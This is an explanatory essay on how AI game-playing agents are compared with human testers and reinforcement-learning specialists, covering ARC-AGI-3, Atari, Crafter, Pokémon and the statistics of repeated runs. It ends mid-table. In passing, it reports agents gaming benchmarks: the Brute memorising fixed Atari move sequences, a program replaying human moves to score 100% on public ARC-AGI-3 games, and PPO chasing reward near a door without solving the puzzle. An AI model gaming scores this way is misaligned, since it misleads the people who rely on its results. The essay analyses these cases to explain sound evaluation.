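ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, referring to its rule that at least two people must complete each game. A typical person does not complete all of them. In the public data, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended with a full solution, and people completed about 63% of the levels in the games they attempted.

OpenAI used the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% under the benchmark's formula. OpenAI gives no details of its calculation, but the figure is plausible because testers who don't finish a game get no credit for the late levels they miss, which carry the most weight, and slow play lowers their score on the levels they complete.

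With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. That is 62 points below the nominal human score but, by this estimate, only about ten points below the average tester. The comparison does not apply to the official leaderboard, because its semi-private games are harder for people too.

momom2 objects that humans score 100% by definition, since the baseline comes from successful players and the paper does not analyze what the average person would score. The objection is correct as a description of the scale. A score of 100% means matching the people who succeeded, and a reader who takes it for average human performance will overestimate people. However, the baseline is still useful for measuring how efficiently an agent learns, provided that readers know which players it represents.

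ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, had a similar problem. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* explains that the benchmark's human score of 100% meant that at least two people had at least partially solved each task. Its author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 semi-private tasks.

Comparing a strong agent only with successful players makes its result more impressive. GPT-6 Astra, run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize describes this as beating the median tested human, but most people never completed the hardest levels, so the median tester had no action count on them.

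Astra had other advantages, since it had no 30-minute limit and the payment scheme gave people little reason to save actions. Its run cost about $315 for each of the 55 games, while participants cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. The result is strong evidence that Astra needs less experience of a game than most people do, but the same people might have used fewer actions if asked to.

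### The same games with different instructions

In a second human study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recruited paid players through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked them to talk continuously while playing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The researchers told players that detailed commentary mattered more than speed. Each player first had ten minutes to complete a practice game, and those who failed were excluded. The rest could play up to three games, with up to an hour for each.

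The researchers analyzed only completed games, 144 in total, played by 64 people. The data therefore don't measure how often people fail, and the players were a more select group than ARC Prize's. They took an average of about 950 actions per completed game, while NVIDIA's agent AVO finished all 25 games with an average of 265. Nobody had asked these players to be efficient, so their action counts would make a poor baseline. But unlike a score, the recordings show what people were doing with their actions.

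Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to mark when each human player first understood each rule, and found 97 of 100 checked annotations correct. They did the same for successful runs by language models with elaborate harnesses. After recognizing all the main rules of a level, people took another 95 actions on average to complete it, and the models took 49.

A large part of the models' advantage in action counts may therefore come from how they play once they understand the game. A model with a harness such as Schema can calculate an exact route, while a person who knows the rules may still misjudge distances or have to try a plan to see whether it works. RHAE combines learning the game and playing it afterward into one number, although ARC Prize presents it mainly as a measure of learning.

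People also seemed to explore differently from the models. Of the human actions meant to gather information, 41% explored something unfamiliar without a definite hypothesis, compared with 11% for the models. In both groups, 49% of these actions tested a specific hypothesis. Loose descriptions of rules, such as saying that an enemy "follows" the player without working out its delay, appeared in half of the human runs and 14% of the models' runs.

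These comparisons depend partly on how models and people express themselves. Models write notes and code that state rules exactly, while people talking aloud leave a lot unsaid. Liu and colleagues suggest this is one reason they recorded 593 mistaken beliefs in the models' runs and only 15 in people's.

### Two students on GameWorld

Ouyang and colleagues used only two people as the human reference for GameWorld, a novice who had never seen the games and an expert who had studied all the rules and practiced the controls. The table compares the two players' progress with that of the best model, Gemini 3 Flash.

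| Genre | Novice (%) | Expert (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 55.5 | 73.9 | 26.3 |
| Platform | 65.6 | 88.0 | 41.2 |
| Puzzle | 63.1 | 77.1 | 54.8 |
| Endless running | 72.0 | 87.8 | 55.4 |
| Simulation | 62.0 | 86.0 | 21.1 |

The novice completed 55.3% of the tasks and the expert 77.1%. The 21.8-point difference is slightly larger than the best agent's success rate of 21.2%. Practice may explain the difference, but the two students may also have differed in talent or gaming experience, and a study with one person in each condition cannot separate these causes.

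It is fairly safe to conclude that agents were well behind people in spring 2026, but comparisons within a genre depend more on who the human player was. On puzzles, Gemini made 87% as much progress as the novice, so it would have matched a slightly weaker player.

Ouyang and colleagues limited the two students to 100 inputs per task, the same as the agents, but a person's input is not necessarily equivalent to a model's. Each model action lasts a fixed fraction of a second, whereas a person can hold down an arrow key and run much further on a single press. On the other hand, the semantic action jump_right counts as one action for a model, while a person may need two key presses for the same jump. The limit also makes both students look worse than they would in ordinary play, where key presses are unlimited.

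A baseline from one or two people can still be useful for a first check, and other researchers rely on such baselines. *VISTA*, for example, uses one novice's performance as a reference for first-time human play. However, researchers cannot calculate from a single player how much another novice's results would differ.

### Learning over repeated attempts

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people and agents improve with practice, using 20 new text games whose hidden rules often defy common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion, but hard work does not. People and agents played most games five times and the five hardest ten times, so they could apply what they had learned in earlier attempts.

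A score of 100 is a reference value for the best possible result, rather than a human or agent result, so people and agents can appear on the same scale. The researchers established this value exactly for 14 of the games and estimated or partly proved it for the others.

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. They were paid to take part, with extra rewards for the highest scores, and could not use AI tools or write code. The table compares them with the best agent in the study, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Improvement is a player's average score in the last few attempts minus their average in the first few.

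| Player | Best attempt | Average of all attempts | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Top three students on each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 |
| Top five students on each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| All eligible students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the best people score higher than the best agent, as the first row shows. But the agent's best attempts averaged almost twice those of all eligible students, and only one of the agents tested, GPT-5 Mini in the OpenCode harness, scored below the student average. Comparing agents with the average student would therefore suggest that agents learn better than people.

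The first row is also a composite of the highest student score on each game, so up to 20 different people contributed to it. Each agent's figure is an average over three trials. If an agent's best scores in the three trials are 40, 60 and 80, its result is 60. Choosing its best trial, as the researchers chose the best student, would give 80. The students' lead of 2.5 points comes from choosing the best of more than 20 people, so it is weak evidence that people can score higher than agents.

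The ban on students using code favored the agents. In the game Model Auditor, players probe a machine to work out its hidden rules and then predict its output. One agent wrote a program to search for rules that fitted its observations and scored 100 in its last two attempts. The two best students almost stopped testing the machine in later attempts. The task is tedious without a computer, and they may have lost interest or become confident too early.

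The researchers also suggest that people explore more than the agents do. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, the top three students' consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for agents using Opus 5. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and the agents in 52 of 238 (22%). This second difference could easily be due to chance. Both comparisons include only the most successful students, who may have ranked highest because they happened to try something different.

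*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) examines whether experience changes how players choose their moves. The study used Othello, Four in a Row and CircleCat, three games in which the obvious move is often a mistake. In Othello, for instance, beginners tend to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. In CircleCat, the player places walls to trap a cat before it reaches the edge of the board.

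For each game, the researchers wrote a greedy rule that always picks the obvious move, and used a search program or a similar calculation to assess every possible move. A position counts as a trap if the greedy move is much worse than the best one. The researchers then measured how often players chose something better than the greedy move there. For example, if the greedy move in an Othello position is worth 2 and the best move is worth 8, a player who chooses a move worth 3 has avoided the trap, although a much better move was available.

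The study recruited 32 people, including master's and doctoral students, who reported no recent experience with the games. The usable data cover 12 people for Four in a Row, 11 for Othello and 9 for CircleCat, each of whom played at least 11 games. Most moved away from greedy play. In Four in a Row, all 12 chose the strongest move more often by the end, and in CircleCat, all 9 became better at closing off the cat's escape routes. Results this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for one Othello measure, keeping more moves available than the opponent, on which only 7 of 11 people improved.

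Guo and colleagues then tested four agent designs that store lessons from earlier games, each over 128 games. The agents sometimes improved, but only temporarily. They wrote down sensible principles, such as looking for threats before moving, but then failed to apply them. Some could not reliably work out where a piece would land in Four in a Row, so good strategic advice helped them little.

The comparison is uneven because the agents played a long series of games. An agent had to maintain its improvement over 128 games to count as a stable learner, while some people stopped after 11. The study provides good evidence that people improve quickly at these games, but nobody tested whether they would still play as well after a hundred more.

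## Reinforcement-learning baselines: training on the game against playing it cold

In the studies of human learning, people improved at unfamiliar games within about a dozen attempts. A specialist RL agent may need millions of moves to improve, and it usually makes nearly all of them before anyone records its score. A table that lists this score next to a zero-shot language model's therefore compares an agent that has finished training on the game with a model on its first attempt.

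### What each player brings to the game

| | Specialist RL agent | Language model playing zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on the game | Up to millions of games before the test | None before the test |
| Reward | Arrives during training and changes the network | Appears in the prompt, if at all, and leaves the network unchanged |
| Observation | Usually small images or arrays of game data | Usually text, a grid or a full screenshot |
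| Action rate | Often several actions a second | Often several seconds per action, with the game paused |
| Prior knowledge | Usually none | Anything useful in its training text |
| Computing cost before play | A separate training run for each game | None for the individual game |
| Computing cost of play | Very low | Tokens for every move |

Many systems differ from this pattern in one or two rows. *PARL* (Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger, 2025) gives a language model access to reward by writing past states, actions and rewards into its prompt, so the model can learn by trial and error with its parameters fixed. This method matched or beat conventional RL agents, but only in simple environments.

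The two costs also fall at different times. Suppose training a specialist costs $1,000 and each game it then plays costs almost nothing, while a language model needs no training but costs $5 per game. The language model is cheaper for the first 200 games and more expensive after that. Switching to a different video game means paying to train the specialist again. DreamerV3, an RL system that learns to predict a game and practices inside its own predictions, used one training configuration on more than 150 tasks. As Luo and colleagues explain, it still learned a separate network for each task, so researchers could not reuse the skill it learned on one task for another.

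### Thirty-eight days or two hours of Atari

RL researchers usually train an Atari agent on 200 million frames of each game. At 60 frames a second, this is about 38.6 days of continuous play. A person playing eight hours a day would need almost four months. The emulator can produce the same frames in about nine hours at top speed, although updating the network takes extra time.

Atari 100k, a version of the test for agents that learn quickly, allows 100,000 decisions per game. Agents usually repeat each action for four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play, which is usually described as two hours. The larger budget, 200 million frames, is 500 times this size. Dividing 200 million by 100,000 gives 2,000, but that wrongly compares frames with decisions.

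The earliest Atari tests fixed the number of training episodes rather than the number of frames. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* criticizes this because agents that play well early on survive longer and so get more training. An agent that lasts five minutes per episode gets five times as much practice as one that dies after a minute. Counting frames removes this advantage by giving both agents the same amount of play.

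### Why Atari scores were hard to compare

Two Atari scores may come from different tests even if the agents had equal practice. The original emulator had no randomness, so the same moves always led to the same result. An agent could do well by memorizing a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

A program called the Brute exploits this. It records every sequence of moves it has tried, repeats the best one, and occasionally changes a move at random to look for a better one. In an earlier test, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

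*Sticky actions* make such memorization much less useful. On each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a player switches from right to left, the character moves left at once 75% of the time. The old action continues for all four frames of a decision only once in 256 times (0.25⁴), so a player who watches the screen can easily recover. But a memorized run with 100 changes of direction has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of going exactly as planned.

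The next table gives average points for the Brute and the Deep Q-Network (DQN) after 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's score on Asterix falls from twice the network's score to a tenth of it. The network's own scores hardly change, which is good evidence that sticky actions penalize memorization without making the games much harder.

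Other researchers varied the starting position. The DQN study began each test with a random number of idle moves, but these have no effect in Freeway, and the game is still predictable after they end. Another method starts the agent at a random point in a recorded human game. This tests a wider range of situations but can change the highest possible score. In Pong, for example, an agent that starts late in a match can no longer win all 21 points.

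An agent's reported score also depends on which version of it researchers choose to report. The DQN study tested its network repeatedly during training and reported the best version, which hides any later collapse and favors lucky test results. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends averaging scores over the last 100 training episodes at several fixed points, such as 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. Some researchers also ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, while others let it play until the game was over.

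Language-model benchmarks have some of the same problems. The program that scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human moves works for the same reason as the Brute. Sticky actions would probably stop it, but they would also make the number of actions depend partly on luck, and RHAE is based on that number.

### Crafter: reading the paper or practicing for a million steps

An early direct comparison between a language model and RL agents used Crafter, the simplified Minecraft that is also part of BALROG. *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the research paper that introduced the game. GPT-4's training data ended before Crafter came out, so the data is unlikely to have covered the game.

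SPRING first goes through the paper paragraph by paragraph and keeps the paragraphs that would help a player. A language model then uses these to list the game's objects, goals, actions and requirements. Before every move, GPT-4 answers nine fixed questions, such as which objects are nearby, whether the last action worked and which task comes first. Its answer to the ninth question names the action to take.

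The game gives one point of reward for each of its 22 achievements and small amounts for gaining or losing health. The benchmark's main score uses the percentage of episodes, *s*ᵢ, in which the agent unlocks each achievement:

score = exp((1/22) × Σ ln(1 + *s*ᵢ)) − 1.

The logarithm gives more weight to gains on rare achievements. Raising the success rate on one achievement from 0% to 1% increases the score as much as raising it from 49% to 99%, because both double 1 + *s*ᵢ.

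| Player | Practice steps | Score (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 50.5 | 14.3 |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 0 | 27.3 | 12.3 |
| DreamerV3 | 1 million | 14.5 | 11.7 |
| PPO | 1 million | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Random play | 0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

SPRING scored almost twice as high as DreamerV3, the best RL agent, but its reward was only 5% higher, which is well within the variation between runs. Difficult achievements, such as collecting iron and making stone tools, count heavily toward the score, and SPRING reached them much more often. It never placed a stone, an easy achievement that random play often reaches, because the paper it was given about the game does not present this as useful.

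Most of SPRING's advantage came from the text it was given. With only a description of the actions, its reward fell from 12.3 to 8.2, and with no background text at all it fell to 0.5, below random play. With the paper but GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the reward was 3.3, so the benefit also depended on the model's ability to use the paper.

SPRING's harness also identified the tiles on the screen and described them in words, with distances and directions, whereas RL agents usually learn Crafter from its images. The RL agents had to stop training after a million steps, a limit set by Crafter's creator, so the table does not show how well they would have played with more training.

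The observation format can greatly affect scores in this kind of game. *GlyphBench* tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Craftax, a longer version of Crafter with nine floors. Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with a grid of text symbols, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the game's original text format. GPT-6 Astra later earned 51.4% with the symbols, though in only one episode and with a harness that supplied guidance for each floor.

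A fairer version of the Crafter test would give the RL agents the paper too. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) does this with Atari, using the games' instruction manuals to help RL agents learn. RL agents can therefore benefit from text too, although language models need much less machinery to use it.

### Pokémon battles and speedruns

The PokéAgent Challenge, which Karten and colleagues ran at NeurIPS 2025, brought RL agents, language models and search programs into one competition with more than 100 teams. Earlier Pokémon demonstrations had used different measures, with results of 406 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6,470 steps for GPT-5.

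In the battling track, two players choose moves at the same time without knowing everything about each other's team. A battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns, with about nine choices per turn. The organizers trained their own RL agents on 4 million records of human play and 18 million battles between programs. At ten minutes each, those 18 million battles would take a person more than 340 years of nonstop play. The strongest of these agents could compete with top human players but were not superhuman.

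The organizers' language models had never trained on the game, but they had help from a harness that could search ahead and have them judge the resulting positions. The usual limit of 60 to 90 seconds per turn was too short for the models, so the organizers added an almost unlimited timer.

RL and search still won clearly. The final tournaments had 16 places across two sets of rules. Teams that built on the organizers' RL agents took 13 of them, another RL agent took one, and the search program FoulPlay took two. FoulPlay and PA-Agent, one of the RL teams, each won a tournament. No team that relied on language-model reasoning qualified.

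This is good evidence that specialists were stronger at Pokémon battles in 2025. Part of the gap may reflect how people entered the contest, since the organizers gave every team strong RL agents to start from. A team improving one of these agents had a large head start over a team building a language-model agent.

In the speedrunning track, agents played Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym, a route with 15 milestones. The game kept running while they computed their next action. They received the screen and some data about their Pokémon, but not the positions of obstacles or the solutions to puzzles.

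| Player | Method | Time to first gym |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | Practiced play | 18 min |
| Heatz | Scripts from a language model, then imitation and RL | 40 min |
| Average human player | Ordinary play | 1 h 22 min |
| Anthonys | Language model with a harness | 1 h 29 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Organizers' harness | About 2 h 24 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Organizers' harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

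Only 6 of the 22 teams with valid entries finished the route, and models without a harness made almost no progress. Heatz, the winner, was more than twice as fast as the best entry that used only a language model and a harness. But Heatz also used a language model to divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each one. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with RL.

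The second-place team used RL alone and took nearly twice as long as Heatz, so its time was much closer to the best language model's. None of these times includes training. The RL agents could practice the same route in advance, while a language model had to work out much of it during the timed run.

Counting actions instead of minutes changes the ranking. Deepest, a language-model team, came fifth by time but finished in 649 actions, the fewest of any team, compared with 1,608 for Heatz. One action can include several button presses, so the totals aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that much of Heatz's lead came from acting quickly rather than from finding a more efficient route.

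### Learning during the test: the ARC-AGI-3 preview

An RL agent can learn a game as it plays, without practicing in advance. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a 30-day competition in which agents had to do this on three hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network and a simple form of RL. The network learned to predict which actions would change the picture, so the agent could try those first. In the public game vc33, the agent made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned what it could click on.

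| Agent | Main method | Score (%) | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network that learns during play | 12.58 | 18 | 255,964 |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a special-purpose programming language | 8.04 | 5 | 11,890 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of game states and a small network | 6.71 | 13 | 109,108 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model | 4.37 | 5 | 7,226 |
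| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 2.24 | 11 | 39,881 |

StochasticGoose used about 14,200 actions per completed level, compared with 2,400 for Fluxonian and 1,400 for Play Zero Agent. The language-model agents did not get as far but used far fewer actions. These averages include actions on levels that an agent never finished, so they overstate how many actions a completed level took and make agents that give up early look better than they should.

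The result is weak evidence about the best language models of the time, because independent developers built the entries and ARC Prize tested only eight of them on the hidden games. ARC Prize also concluded that random search could beat some of the preview games, which suited an agent whose main skill was avoiding useless actions.

The full benchmark blocked much of this approach with the random-play checks that *ARC-AGI-3* describes. The official action limit, five times the human median, would also stop an agent after 100 actions on a level that takes people 20, well before it made 350 useless clicks. Tufa Labs, which built StochasticGoose, later used a language model for The Duck.

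### Puzzles: search against learning

*PuzzleJAX* (2025) compares RL and language models with plain search. It runs small puzzle games written in PuzzleScript, a language that hobbyists and professional designers have used since 2013. Many of the games have familiar parts but unusual rules. In one, the player moves letters to spell "cat" or "act", but can only push some letters and only pull others.

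The researchers first used breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on. With a limit of a million search steps, it solved every level of several games, including the boulder game Slidings. It solved none of the levels in Zen Puzzle Garden, where the player rakes a square of sand, because the number of possible paths grows too quickly.

PPO, also trained on each level for 5 million steps, did well when solutions were short, as in Slidings, but often learned moves that seemed to make progress without leading to a solution. In Atlas Shrank, the agent's reward increased as it got closer to a door, so it learned to stand several floors directly below the door, although the solution required walking away to build stairs from boulders.

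Language models also did well on Slidings, where o3-mini won every game and DeepSeek-R1 won 91%. On Sokoban, o3-mini won half its games. None of the tested models made much progress on the spelling puzzle, although they could presumably spell both words.

Each method had different advantages. The search program could try moves in a perfect copy of the game and return to any earlier position. PPO trained on the same level it was tested on, with a reward that measured distance from the goal. The language models received the rules as code and the current position, but had no record of earlier moves, no notes and no way to undo a mistake. *PuzzleJAX* acknowledges that this may have been a poor way to test them and that the tests need to be repeated with newer models. Its evidence that search beats a basic RL agent on small puzzles is stronger, because search used far fewer steps in the game.

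A smaller comparison, *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), found that the result depended on the game. PPO won 64% of its games of Aliens, more than most of the nine language models. None of the language models won a game of Boulder Dash.

### Agentick: the same tasks and the same levels

Differences between games matter less in *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), because every agent plays the same 37 grid-world tasks at four levels of difficulty. The benchmark generates 25 test levels for each task at each difficulty and a separate set for training, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a map. A score of 0 means random play, and 1 means matching a program written to solve the task. This is the formula for human-normalised scores, with the program in place of the human.

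| Agent | Training on the tasks | Observation | Overall score | Success, easy (%) | Success, expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 250,000 moves by the solving programs | Text grid | 0.447 | 64.7 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | None | Text grid | 0.309 | 49.4 | 18.9 |
| PPO | 2 million steps per task and difficulty | Small gray images | 0.287 | 60.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | Text grid | 0.228 | 44.5 | 9.8 |

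PPO trained a separate network for each of the 148 combinations of task and difficulty, for 296 million steps in total. It beat GPT-5 mini on the easy levels but fell behind on the harder ones, even though it had trained on those too. PPO was also the best of these agents at tasks that involved cooperating with or chasing other characters, while GPT-5 mini did best at tasks with changing or unfamiliar rules.

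After 500,000 steps of practice on every task and difficulty, PPO scored 0.226, almost the same as Qwen3.5-4B without training on the game. This comparison applies to these tasks and observations, and it depends heavily on the reward. When PPO received a reward only at the end of each episode instead of along the way, it scored 0.074 after the same number of steps.

Berseth warns that the agents did not have equal computing power, supervision or observations. PPO had to learn to recognize objects in small gray images, while the language models received labeled objects in text. Some of GPT-5 mini's lead could come from this difference. Training PPO for longer would probably not have helped much, since it had almost stopped improving by the end. A different RL algorithm might have done better, and so might a leading language model, since GPT-5 mini is one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

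Fine-tuning almost doubled Qwen3.5-4B's score. The model learned by imitating correct moves rather than by trial and error, so it is neither a zero-shot player nor an RL agent. This kind of training requires a program or person that already plays well.

### NetHack and hand-written knowledge

People can also give an agent prior knowledge by writing it down as rules. In the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021, rule-based bots beat bots trained by deep RL by a wide margin, though no bot came close to winning the game.

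The bots' rules contained knowledge that an RL agent would have to discover through many deaths. Language models' training data includes much of the same advice, but the best model in BALROG's text-only test made less than 2% progress. The competition and BALROG used different measures, so the gap between the bots and the language models can't be calculated from the published results. Scoring the bots on BALROG's progress scale would allow a direct comparison. It would also separate knowing NetHack's rules from applying them for thousands of turns, which the bots do automatically.

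### Language models that practice

Language models can also learn a game by RL, so the two kinds of player overlap. *GlyphBench* trained a single Qwen3.5-4B model on 100 games this way. Each of the 100 updates used 1,024 playthroughs, or about 102,000 in all. The model's average return on new levels rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The trained model has practiced as an RL agent does, but it started with a language model's knowledge and plays all 100 games with one network. Because of that practice, its new score is not a zero-shot result. It is also not a typical specialist score, since practice on one game may have helped or harmed its play on another.

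Reinforcement learning (RL) on the games may raise scores less than choosing a stronger model. On 303 games, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.436 points higher than Qwen3.5-4B without any training on them, while RL raised the smaller model's score by 0.307 points on a set of 100 games. The comparison is rough because the sets of games differ.

The training also improved performance outside the games. On a collection of reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 63.5%, compared with 62.3% after similar training on mathematics and 59.0% after training on code. The lead over mathematics training is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Tests on competition mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive. *SPIRAL* (2025) also found that reasoning patterns carried over to mathematics after a model trained by playing tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself.

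In another approach, the model's parameters stay fixed and a program plays the game. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) has a language model write programs that play Atari games and revise them after seeing the results. The finished program can act as quickly as an RL agent. The revisions amount to practice, so a fair report would include every game the model used to make them.

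### Are language models more sample-efficient?

A player is more sample-efficient if it reaches the same level of play with less experience of the game. In both SPRING and *Agentick*, a language model with no practice beat an RL agent that had made at least a million moves. People often have results like these in mind when they call language models sample-efficient, but neither model learned anything from playing. If a language model scores 40 on both its first and hundredth attempts while an RL agent rises from 0 to 60, only the RL agent has learned, even though the language model started ahead.

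To show that a language model learns better from experience than an RL agent, researchers would need to give both an unfamiliar game, the same observations and the same information about the rules. They would count every action from the first one and record the scores at several points. The RL agent could start with a network trained on other games, since the language model also brings general knowledge. If both started with similar scores and the language model improved faster, it would be the better learner. If it was ahead from the first move, that advantage would come from what it already knew.

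No published comparison meets all these conditions. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest, because its games are new and its scoring counts every action. In the 2025 preview, the RL network completed the most levels but used hundreds of thousands of actions. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra, with a harness that preserved its reasoning, could finish the official games in fewer actions than the human baseline on almost every level. The games and rules had changed since the preview, but the difference in action counts is so large that an RL agent starting from scratch would be very unlikely to match Astra.

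Current language models are therefore much more sample-efficient on new puzzle games if a sample means an action in the game, but not if samples also include the text and other data used to train the models. There is less evidence for games that require long practice. When Guo and colleagues had language-model agents store lessons over 128 board games, the improvements did not last.

### Do specialists set the ceiling?

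The claim that specialists achieve the highest scores concerns the best score each kind of agent can reach, however long that takes. To test it, researchers would train the specialist until it stopped improving and give the language model its best harness and as many attempts as it could use. Both would need the same observations and the same clock. The specialist should also be strong, because beating a poorly trained network would not show that a language model can beat specialists in general.

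This condition rules out much of the evidence against the claim. PPO's 2 million steps in *Agentick* are few compared with the 50 million decisions in a standard Atari run. Small changes to training settings also affect results. In *GlyphBench*, changing how far each update moved the network raised the final return on an easy version of Snake from 0.587 to 0.900 with the same number of games, but a slightly larger change made training collapse. Researchers who use default settings may therefore report a maximum score for reinforcement learning that is much too low.

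The Pokémon battles are the best evidence that RL and search agents beat language models, since many teams tried to build the strongest possible agent and the language models lost even with extra time to think. But those were the models of 2025, and language models have since gone from less than 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Rerunning the tournament with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would show whether RL and search still lead.

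Specialists have a more secure advantage in real-time games, because a small trained network can act many times a second. Pausing the game while the agent decides removes this speed advantage, so a specialist's lead in real time may not mean that it makes better decisions.

Even a strong specialist agent can fall far short of the best human players, so its score does not mark the limit of possible play. Rainbow's median Atari score was 4.2% of the human record, and Heatz took more than twice as long as the top speedrunner in Pokémon Emerald. Heatz and the fine-tuned Qwen model also each beat the pure RL agents in its comparison by combining a language model with training on the game.

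## Repeated runs, checking and reporting

Many of the scores compared so far come from a single run, and the same agent would probably score differently if it played again. Researchers need to know how much scores vary between runs before they can tell whether one agent is better than another. A score can also be misleading if researchers kept only the best attempts or if the scoring program measured progress incorrectly.

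### Why the same agent gets different scores

An agent's Tetris score depends partly on which pieces come up. The program generates them from a starting number called the random seed, and the same seed always produces the same pieces. Testing every agent on the same single seed makes the comparison even, but the result may reflect an unusual sequence of pieces, so a thorough test uses many seeds.

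The model also varies between runs. It usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. In practice, output still varies at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. Servers can round the same calculation slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are handling, and a tiny difference can change which token ranks first. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation.

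Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. In a game, one early difference can decide the run. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake on each move, its chance of surviving 100 moves is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so it would lose most runs of that length even though almost all its moves are safe. Halving the risk to 0.5% raises the chance of survival to 61%.

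*lmgame-Bench* rates Sokoban as having low fault tolerance, because a single wrong push can make a level impossible. In 2048, by contrast, mistakes gradually use up the space on the board. Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt, and two carefully written prompts can produce scores more than a standard deviation apart. Using a program to optimize the prompts reduced this variation by 34% to 64% in 2048, but scores in Super Mario Bros. still varied widely.

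An agent's best run is weak evidence of its reliability. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on office software, Opus and Qwen both scored 0.80 in their best of three attempts at an expense claim, but Qwen scored lower on its other two.

### How uncertain a success rate is

If an agent wins three of five runs, its measured success rate *p* is 60%. The standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate, is

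√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) = 0.22,

where *n* is the number of runs. A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors in each direction, which here would be from 17% to 103%. The impossible upper limit shows that this method breaks down with so few runs. The Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, works better:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

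| Wins | Success rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60 | 23 to 88 |
| 12 of 20 | 60 | 39 to 78 |
| 60 of 100 | 60 | 50 to 69 |
| 300 of 500 | 60 | 56 to 64 |

Five runs are enough to distinguish an agent that nearly always wins from one that nearly always loses, but usually too few to detect smaller differences. Even five losses in a row are weak evidence that an agent can't win, since an agent that wins 45% of the time would lose all five runs in about one of every 20 five-run tests.

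With several runs per task, researchers can also measure consistency. Suppose an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* runs, and we pick *k* of those runs at random. The chance that at least one is a success is called pass@*k*, and the chance that all of them are is called pass^*k*:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*) and pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With five successes in ten runs, pass@2 is 78% and pass^2 is 22%.

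One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. If every task had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The agent therefore solved some tasks reliably and others almost never, and chance mainly affected its results on the rest.

### Which gaps in GameWorld's ranking mean anything

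Ouyang and colleagues reran their whole benchmark ten times with two Qwen models, using both kinds of controls. The table compares average progress in these reruns with the figures in their published ranking.

| Model and controls | Published ranking (%) | Average of ten reruns (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
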